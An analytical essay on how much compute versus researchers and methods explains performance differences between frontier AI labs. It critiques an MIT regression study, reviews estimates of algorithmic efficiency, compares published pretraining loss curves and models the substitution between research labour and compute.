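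Pay per person is the clearest sign of a shift towards people. Anthropic's average cost per employee reached about $107,000 a month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. Cottier and colleagues had used a median of $330,000 a year for the people who built the models up to 2023. The increase partly reflects Anthropic's soaring valuation, since stock awards made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion in staff costs, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's filing. In the same filing, Anthropic says that talent density matters more than the number of people.

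By contrast, the supply of chips, labs' spending on them and their long-term commitments all suggest that compute gained weight, as do rental prices in 2026. The size of the final training run now fits this trend less clearly. If training compute had kept growing by a factor of four to five a year after GPT-3, a leading model of mid-2026 would have taken more than 10^27 FLOP, but most of that year's Claude models took less than a tenth of that. Labs' total compute has become a better indicator of their scale than the training compute of any one model.

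Labs' accounts may soon stop separating spending on compute cleanly from spending on talent. When an agent writes and runs an experiment that a junior researcher would once have handled, the lab records the cost as compute, although it is paying for research labour. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Anthropic warned investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI."

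## How much of the difference between rival models does compute explain?

Company accounts show what labs spend on compute and staff, but not how much each adds to the quality of a model. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) gathered data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much training compute explains the differences in their scores on one test. "Secret sauce" is their term for whatever lets one developer get more out of the same compute than another.

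The test is MMLU-Pro, a large set of hard multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and physics. Scores are adjusted so that pure guessing earns zero. Training compute is calculated by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

### The regression

The authors first turn each score into log-odds. For a score y, written as a fraction, the log-odds are ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50 per cent gives 0, 80 per cent gives 1.39 and 20 per cent gives −1.39. This makes improvements comparable along the whole scale, because a model that already scores 90 per cent has little room left to gain. They then fit the equation

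ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

Here C is training compute, and β is the rise in log-odds that comes with ten times the compute. The period effect is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures methods that the whole field had learned by then. There are three periods, each nine to twelve months long. The developer effect captures whatever one firm's models have in common. Ten well-known developers each have their own effect, and the rest are grouped by size into three categories, with small developers as the baseline. The residual is the remaining variation, which is specific to the individual model.

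The estimate of β is 0.79, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which took about 5,000 times as much compute by the study's figures. Since 5,000 is about 10^3.7, the extra compute adds 3.7 × 0.79, or about 2.9, to the log-odds. Shared progress between the two periods adds about 0.7.

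For example, a model that scores 20 per cent has log-odds of −1.39. Adding 2.9 raises them to about 1.5, a score of 82 per cent. Adding 0.7 instead raises them to −0.7, a score of 33 per cent.

Any effect in the equation also converts into compute. The question is how many times more compute would have raised the log-odds by the same amount, and the answer is

compute factor = 10^(effect / β)

For shared progress this gives 10^(0.692 / 0.789), or 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times the compute to match a score that a similar developer reached in late 2024. The same conversion gives each developer's efficiency relative to small developers:

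| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60.5 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | about 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | about 9 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | about 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | about 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

A rough 95 per cent range, two standard errors either side of the estimate, means OpenAI could be anything from five times less efficient than a small developer to several hundred times more efficient. OpenAI and Anthropic train near the top of the compute range, where a small error in β produces a large error in the equation's predictions for them. The study is therefore good evidence that some developers are more efficient than others, but it cannot show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is the more efficient.

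Models from the same firm also differ a great deal. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile turns compute into test performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after allowing for developer and release period. This is a gap of about 1.3 in log-odds, or the difference between scoring 35 and 65 per cent. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as likely causes. Some of the spread must also be error in the compute figures, and some models were built for purposes other than answering exam questions. Even so, a firm that could make every model as efficient as its best ones would gain far more than it would from 50 per cent more compute.

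### Dividing up the variation

The equation accounts for 53 per cent of the variation in log-odds across all 809 models (its R²). That share is difficult to divide between the factors because they overlap. OpenAI's models, for instance, tend to be large, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of being made by OpenAI.

A Shapley decomposition, which comes from game theory, deals with the overlap by averaging. It adds the factors to the equation one at a time, records how much each raises R², and repeats this for every possible order. For factor k,

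share of k = average over all orders of [R²(earlier factors and k) − R²(earlier factors)]

Suppose compute alone explains 40 per cent of the variation, developer alone explains 25 per cent, and the two together explain 50 per cent. If compute is counted first, it gets 40 points and developer gets the remaining 10. If developer is counted first, each gets 25. Averaging the two orders gives 32.5 for compute and 17.5 for developer. The study has three factors, so it averages six orders.

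On this measure, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation among all the models and 45 per cent among the 122 from major developers. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14 to 18 per cent of the variation to the developers' own methods. Shared progress explains less. The equation leaves 47 per cent of the variation in the full sample unexplained.

These shares also don't measure how much compute matters between rivals, because most of the variation in compute comes from developers making models of very different sizes, often within one firm. A model at the 95th percentile of the sample used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th, a far larger gap than the one between any two leading labs.

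The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. It includes 770 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, that derive from just 211 base models. Where a derived model had no token count, the dataset uses the base model's. A hobbyist's modified version of a Meta model could therefore be listed under the hobbyist's name with Meta's compute, which makes "small developer" a less clear standard of comparison.

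### Why compute explains 88 per cent of a model but not of a lead

In the study's best-known result, Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to compute. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the authors' research group, puts the figure at 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. These percentages are shares of a model's performance, not of one firm's lead over another.

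To divide up a model's performance, one has to measure it from some starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the starting point is a small developer's model from the first period that took about 10^18 FLOP, roughly twice as much as AlexNet in 2012:

| Contribution to log-odds | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^18 FLOP | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| Shared progress | 0 | 0.7 |
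| Developer | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Individual model | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Total | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| Compute's share of the total | 77% | 88% |

So the 88 per cent is compute's share of the performance gap between a tiny model and GPT-4.5, and it depends on the starting point. If the starting point were 10^22 FLOP, compute would account for 52 per cent of Llama 2's performance and 81 per cent of GPT-4.5's.

If two rival models compared at the same date were both trained with 10^26 FLOP, compute explains most of what each can do, but it can't explain any difference between them. OpenAI had about one and a half times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. If their training runs had differed in the same proportion, the equation would predict an advantage for OpenAI of 0.14 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 80 to 82 per cent. The spread among models from a single firm is about nine times as large.

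On the study's figures, extra compute was enough to produce the whole improvement over time from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the individual-model effect subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals. That follows if a rival might fall behind in compute by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, but not if the gap is a factor of one and a half.

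### Are the compute figures right?

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. For this and 15 other models, the paper relies on LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes its own estimates of model sizes, and acknowledges that the figures are very uncertain. The paper's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent of the chips' top speed, that comes to 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so the study's figure is probably 7 to 30 times too high. If the true figure was 3 × 10^26, compute rose nearly 400-fold from Llama 2, not 5,000-fold, and contributed about 2.0 to the log-odds instead of 2.9. Compute would still be by far the largest contributor. GPT-4.5 would also look less wasteful, because its apparent inefficiency came partly from the study's overestimate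 of its compute.

Estimates for other closed models have similar problems. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders also judge a model's size partly by its scores. Epoch AI, for example, searches for very large models by checking which ones score as well as models of known size. It would be circular to use a compute estimate based on high scores as evidence that compute produces high scores.

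Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 closed models and report that compute remains the main source of progress at the frontier. The best remaining model is DeepSeek V3, and they list its training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP. That figure is consistent with counting all 671 billion of its parameters. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters, in this case 37 billion, to process each token. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 18 times less.

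The log-odds of DeepSeek V3's score are 1.8 higher than those of Llama 2 70B. Scaling contributes 1.5 of this with the study's compute figure, but only about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the difference, with the corrected figure and the same β. DeepSeek's efficiency is also probably well above 2.3 times that of a small developer. The check meant to protect the result from bad compute figures therefore depends on a bad figure itself, though a full correction would require estimating the whole equation again, which might change β.

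The results also change when the sample includes only the 61 larger models from major developers. Ten times the compute then adds 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. The 5,000-fold rise in compute would contribute 1.7, and shared progress would be equivalent to about a 50-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold one. OpenAI's efficiency relative to Meta's rises from about 2 times to about 31. If compute estimates for the largest closed models are too high, that alone would flatten the slope, so 0.47 may well be too low. But these models are the most relevant for comparing leading labs, and an estimate of relative efficiency that changes from 2 to 31 depending on the sample is not much use.

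The same regression ranks xAI as the most efficient of the ten developers, but Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

### What counts as a developer's skill?

A high developer effect may reflect better methods, but it may also reflect training on a larger model's outputs. According to Epoch AI, distillation and synthetic data can use a lot of compute and improve a model considerably, yet the usual counts of training compute often leave them out.

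The study tracks, for example, the smallest model from a major developer to pass 15 per cent on the test. The compute required falls 50-fold over the period, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and the study attributes the fall about equally to shared progress and the developers' own methods. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters, then retraining what was left on about 94 billion tokens with the original as teacher. The study's figure for Minitron, 10^21.4 FLOP, matches the retraining alone. Training the original model took about 300 times as much compute.

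Microsoft's very high efficiency probably has a similar explanation. Its small Phi models learned partly from text that OpenAI's larger models had written. Designing these recipes took real skill, but they would have achieved little without an expensive model for the small ones to learn from.

Tuning for a particular test can produce the same effect. The paper repeats its analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and compute again accounts for about three-quarters of the best models' performance. But the estimate of shared progress rises from 7.5 to 11 times, and the estimate of the spread within firms rises from 41 to 186 times. The paper suggests that some developers may have aimed at mathematics in particular. Neither test measures how well a model completes long programming tasks, which by 2026 were a large part of what customers paid for.

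Some of the improvement that the equation attributes to compute may likewise be due to researchers. OpenAI's bet on GPT-3 shows how good judgement can lead a lab to use more compute, and labs with good results also find it easier to raise money for the next run.

The study also errs in the opposite direction, because it measures the compute used to train each finished model but leaves out the research compute a lab spends learning how to train it. If a lab runs thousands of experiments and discovers a method that halves the compute needed for training, the discovery counts as the developer's secret sauce, even though it took a great deal of compute to find. Determining which error is larger would require data on each lab's research compute and staff over several years, and labs publish very little of either.

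### Comparisons since reasoning models arrived

The data end in March 2025, just as reasoning models were taking over. Developers train these models with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because they could not count the compute these models use while answering. When they put the ten back in, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

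Since then, training compute has become a worse guide to which model is better. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining followed by $2 million of post-training does as well as an older recipe with $200 million of pretraining. OpenAI used the new methods to train GPT-5, a smaller model that beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute.

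OpenAI did not necessarily need less compute overall. Its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Compute could have mattered as much as before, but in a part of development that the MIT study does not measure.

Pretraining loss also leaves some differences in capability unexplained. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, and that much of the difference came from RL. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss and scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Kaplan. Such scores combine results from many tests, using a method described in *A Rosetta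 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that puts models and tests on one scale even when the models were not all run on the same tests. This method would be a better basis for a study like the MIT one than MMLU-Pro alone.

RL helps with some tasks more than others. Epoch AI tracked four measures of capability and found that progress on three of them sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs had not focused their RL on that kind of task. If so, part of the difference between rival models comes from what each lab chose to train for.

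Comparisons between named labs are rarer and mostly concern single cases. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI itself considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding, a commercially important skill, than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model trained with less compute. An older case comes from a LessWrong discussion, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. DeepMind's Gopher models of 2021 needed about a tenth of the compute to match two families of open models from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. DeepMind had no stronger language model to distil from in 2021, so this looks like an advantage in data or method that had lasted two years.

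By contrast, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and fairly conventional methods, which it described in detail, and the model came close to the best closed models of the time. Using that much compute competently was evidently enough to get near the frontier that year.

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay on labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute is the broadest later attempt to explain gaps between labs. It separately considers these labs' own inventions, their copying of the leaders' methods, and distillation, which is more useful than a single developer effect that combines all three. But its estimates for each are rough, and it does not work out what share of any actual gap is due to compute, algorithms or data.

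The gap between the leading models is now very small. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capability index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. OpenAI's larger supply of compute may help explain its mathematics record, but it cannot explain Anthropic's lead in software engineering.

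## Where do efficiency gains come from, and do they need large compute?

In the MIT regression, progress shared by the whole field between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute. Other researchers have measured such progress over longer periods. The simplest method is to fix a level of performance and compare how much training compute developers needed to reach it at different dates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reviews several attempts to measure this progress. In one, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

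The usual historical estimate for language models, from a comparison of hundreds of models by Ho and colleagues (2024), is that algorithmic efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year, or some 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 2 × 10^11-fold. Better algorithms account for a little under two-fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The estimate for algorithms may be too high because developers with the largest runs also tended to have the best methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. An analysis by Whitfill suggests that correcting for this could cut the total efficiency gain by about a factor of ten.

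*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a higher rate of efficiency gain, about sixfold a year. It uses 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50 per cent. Because these capabilities describe finished models, the sixfold rate can include gains from RL, which estimates based on pretraining loss leave out.

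The highest estimates of efficiency gains are for the compute needed to match a capability level that another model has already reached. Aaron Scher estimated in December 2025 that this compute falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Critics objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which both used a lot of compute for their capabilities. Suppose the first model to reach some level used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, when a more efficient developer could have used 10^25. If another lab matches it a year later with 10^24, the calculation gives a 40-fold gain, even though the compute needed with the best methods has fallen only tenfold.

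The rate of efficiency gains matters a great deal to a lab with little compute. A lab that trains with a tenth of the leader's compute and can use every new method will match the leader's present model in about 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, 15 months if it improves sixfold, or 7 months if it improves 60-fold. The leader will have a better model by then. This calculation assumes that new methods help a small training run as much as a large one, which Gundlach and colleagues doubt.

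### Small experiments find small gains

Gundlach's team started with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They trained small transformers with and without modern components, such as newer ways of encoding word positions and newer optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters). For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

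Together, the tested changes made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard for language before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. The experiments did not cover better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or mixture-of-experts designs. Including rough values for these three from other research raises the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000.

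The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. To match a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To match a transformer at a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much, and they estimate that it needed about 77 times as much at 2017 compute levels. But a transformer without the components added later improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those components save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

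A gap can widen like this when two methods follow scaling laws with different exponents. Suppose the part of the loss that compute can reduce falls as C^−α under the old method and as C^−β under the new one, with β larger than α. The old method then needs more compute than the new one by a factor of

saving = constant × C^(β/α − 1)

where C is the compute used with the new method. If α is 0.08 and β is 0.10, the saving grows as C^0.25. With a thousand times the compute, the same idea saves a factor 5.6 times as large.

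Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the level for notable models in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Saving at 2023 compute | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | No |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | |

The two scale-dependent gains make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. This total differs from the estimate by Ho and colleagues by a factor of 6.5, which remains unexplained. At 10^16 FLOP, the decade's progress may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give.

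These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10^17 FLOP, and the curves extend to more than 100,000 times that much compute. When the researchers made the gap between the exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, and that better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

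Most of the 88 per cent also comes from a single 2017 invention that every leading lab now uses. The result is good evidence that a method's value can depend on scale, but weaker evidence that labs' current improvements depend on it.

### Gains from better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied a more recent period and included changes in training data, which Gundlach's experiments left out. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute.

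Loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different text, so Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Newer text collections may suit such tests particularly well. Even so, 10^19 FLOP is less than it took to train the original transformer, so a large part of recent progress seems available to developers with very little compute. Much of the work behind that progress was collecting and filtering text, which takes skill and effort as well as chips.

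### Who benefits from a scale-dependent method?

If a gain grows with compute, the labs with the most compute benefit most from it, even when everyone knows the method. In the example above, suppose one lab has ten times a rival's compute and both use the new method. Matching the larger lab's results with the old method would take about 18 times as much compute as matching the rival's, so the new method widens the gap between them. A lead of 1.5 times, like OpenAI's over Anthropic at the end of 2025, would grow only to about 1.7 times. Scale-dependent gains are therefore a serious problem for small developers but do little to separate the leaders.

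Rich labs may also be better at finding such methods. An improvement that cuts the compute needed by a factor of four in a very large run may save almost nothing in a small test, or even make the model worse, so a lab that can afford only small tests might drop it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

The transformer is a partial counterexample, since its inventors needed only a small training run to show that it worked. Gundlach estimates that it was already far more efficient than an LSTM at the scale of the time. Large runs later made the transformer more valuable, but inventing it depended much more on having the right idea than on compute.

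### Measuring progress from one year to the next

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The series gains about 63 per cent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its rate of progress relative to them is zero. Both calculations are correct, but a lab choosing its next method only needs to know how that method compares with the one it uses now.

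Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably use such a recent baseline. He asks whether AI systems could sharply accelerate AI research without any growth in chips. If past gains came partly from growing compute, they would overstate what better algorithms can do alone. He agrees but thinks the effect is small.

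In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The company calculates from its 2025 scaling curve that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, a gain of about 3.3-fold. Some of this gain may come from the larger run. To remove that part, the company can train a model with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP, then calculate how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match it. If they would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. The adjustment is modest because training compute has only tripled since the baseline, whereas Gundlach's comparison spans a decade of growth.

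Davidson is guessing at how companies make this calculation, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it. His argument also applies mainly to labs that already have a lot of compute. In another of his invented examples, mixture-of-experts saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. A lab that cannot get beyond 10^20 gets only the 1.1, however often progress is measured. A lab with a lot of compute could therefore keep improving for some time without adding more, while a lab with little would get much less from the same ideas.

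### How can compute matter if the best models need so little?

In a post on 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the recent growth in model capabilities has come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. But he called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, Kaplan expects that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

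These statements are consistent because a final training run uses very little of a leading lab's compute. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days. The company can use most of the rest of the year's research compute to run experiments, generate synthetic data and try out RL. If those experiments make training three times as efficient, the next model improves as much as if it had been trained with three times the compute, although its actual training compute has not changed. The records would then show rapid algorithmic progress and small training runs, even though the lab depends heavily on compute.

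A run of 10^26 FLOP is small by the leading labs' standards, but a lab with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to complete it. Such a run is also nearly 8,000 times the 2023 level in Gundlach's extrapolation, so Anthropic can use scale-dependent methods at a size where they already help a great deal.

Kaplan's account is evidence against the idea that better algorithms require ever larger training runs, because Anthropic's models kept improving even though most of them stayed below 10^26 FLOP. The evidence would be weaker if a few models used much more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on the forum LessWrong, points out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than that.

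### What the loss curves add

Leading labs had long kept their pretraining losses secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published his company's record on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Pachocki sees most other AI techniques as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so he considers loss a good measure of progress. Both companies have discussed using it to help decide when to slow down.

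On held-out material from OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In the usual units, a loss of 0.91 means that a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 40 per cent on average (the geometric mean). GPT-6.2 Astra, with a loss of 0.761, gives it about 47 per cent. Anthropic's losses are much lower, but the two companies did not use a common test, so the losses can't be used to judge whose pretraining is better.

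机器之心 also gives capability scores from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which differ from Epoch AI's published scores:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
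| Anthropic's internal model of November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on capability. OpenAI built o3 as a reasoning model, and its RL training more than made up for its weaker pretraining. Loss and capability are only loosely connected even within one series of Anthropic's models. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 each scored nearly five points higher than the model before, but loss fell by 0.002 for Fable 5.1 and by 0.011 for Fable 5.2.

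METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly then. When loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the rise in the best score did not speed up to a similar degree.

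Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. He cautions that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that the figures may not correct for this, and that the held-out material is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the perplexity curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

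METR has since suggested that differences in how well models use many output tokens may explain why capability did not jump along with loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a model solving a hard problem may write thousands. METR published the hypothesis as a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

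Neither company has shown how much training compute was used for each point, so the curves don't show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Anthropic's curve suggests that the sudden change was partly specific to OpenAI. The loss of Anthropic's leading released models fell by 0.034 in the 15 months from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 0.013 from Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Fable 5.2 that autumn, which is about the same monthly rate. The loss of its unreleased models fell faster, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November.

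The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that fits this difference. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026. This would have let OpenAI apply two years of accumulated research at once and use much more of the compute it had built up in the meantime. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it. If gw is right, OpenAI had the chips well before its researchers worked out how to use them for better pretraining.

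## Can more researchers make up for less compute?

Researchers need compute because they can rarely tell in advance whether an idea will work. To test a new optimiser, for example, a team trains one model with it and one without, then repeats the comparison at several sizes because results from small models may not hold for large ones. Labs also use research compute to generate synthetic data, to find out why large runs fail and to train models they never release.

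All this costs far more than the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for Epoch AI that these runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. They put the shares over roughly the following year at 23 per cent for MiniMax and 12 per cent for Z.ai, although OpenAI had spent more than twenty times as much as either.

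The estimates for the Chinese labs combine spending from their listing documents with assumptions about chip prices and how fast the chips ran. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video models, and without them it would be about 12 per cent too. The figures measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

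A lab that copies the leaders should need fewer experiments and could put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share of compute for final runs fits this prediction but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three labs are too few to settle it. MiniMax and Z.ai both still use much more compute for experiments than for final runs, which Epoch AI takes as evidence that copying does not remove the need for experimental compute.

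A lab with less compute can therefore run fewer experiments. Good researchers can partly make up for this by choosing ideas more carefully, designing smaller tests, stopping failing experiments early and writing code that gets more out of each chip. How much they can make up for depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute.

### A formula for trading one input for the other

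Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Y is research output, K is research compute and L is research labour, all measured relative to a starting level of 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution is s, and r is a convenient way of writing s. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a lab that wants the cheapest mix raises its compute per researcher by s per cent.

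Compute and researchers are substitutes if s is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When s is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a). Greenblatt's formula has this form, with exponents of 0.45 and 0.55. When s is 0, output equals the smaller of K and L, so extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

Suppose a lab hires ten times as many researchers but keeps the same compute, and the two inputs have equal weight. If s is 2.58, then r is 0.612 and 10^0.612 is about 4.1, so

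Y = [0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4.1]^(1/0.612) ≈ 4.6

If s is 0.5, then r is −1 and

Y = [0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1]^(−1) ≈ 1.8

In the second case output can never more than double, however many people the lab hires.

The same formula gives the number of researchers that a lab would need to match a rival with more compute:

| Elasticity s | Output with ten times the researchers | Researchers needed with two-thirds of the rival's compute | Researchers needed with a tenth of the rival's compute |
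|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 1.6 times | about 80 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | no number is enough |
| 0 | no change | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Unless the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is close to zero, a lab in that position could make up the difference with at most about twice as many researchers as the leader. The elasticity matters much more for a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute, which would need ten times as many researchers as the leader at an elasticity of 1 and about eighty times as many at 0.83.

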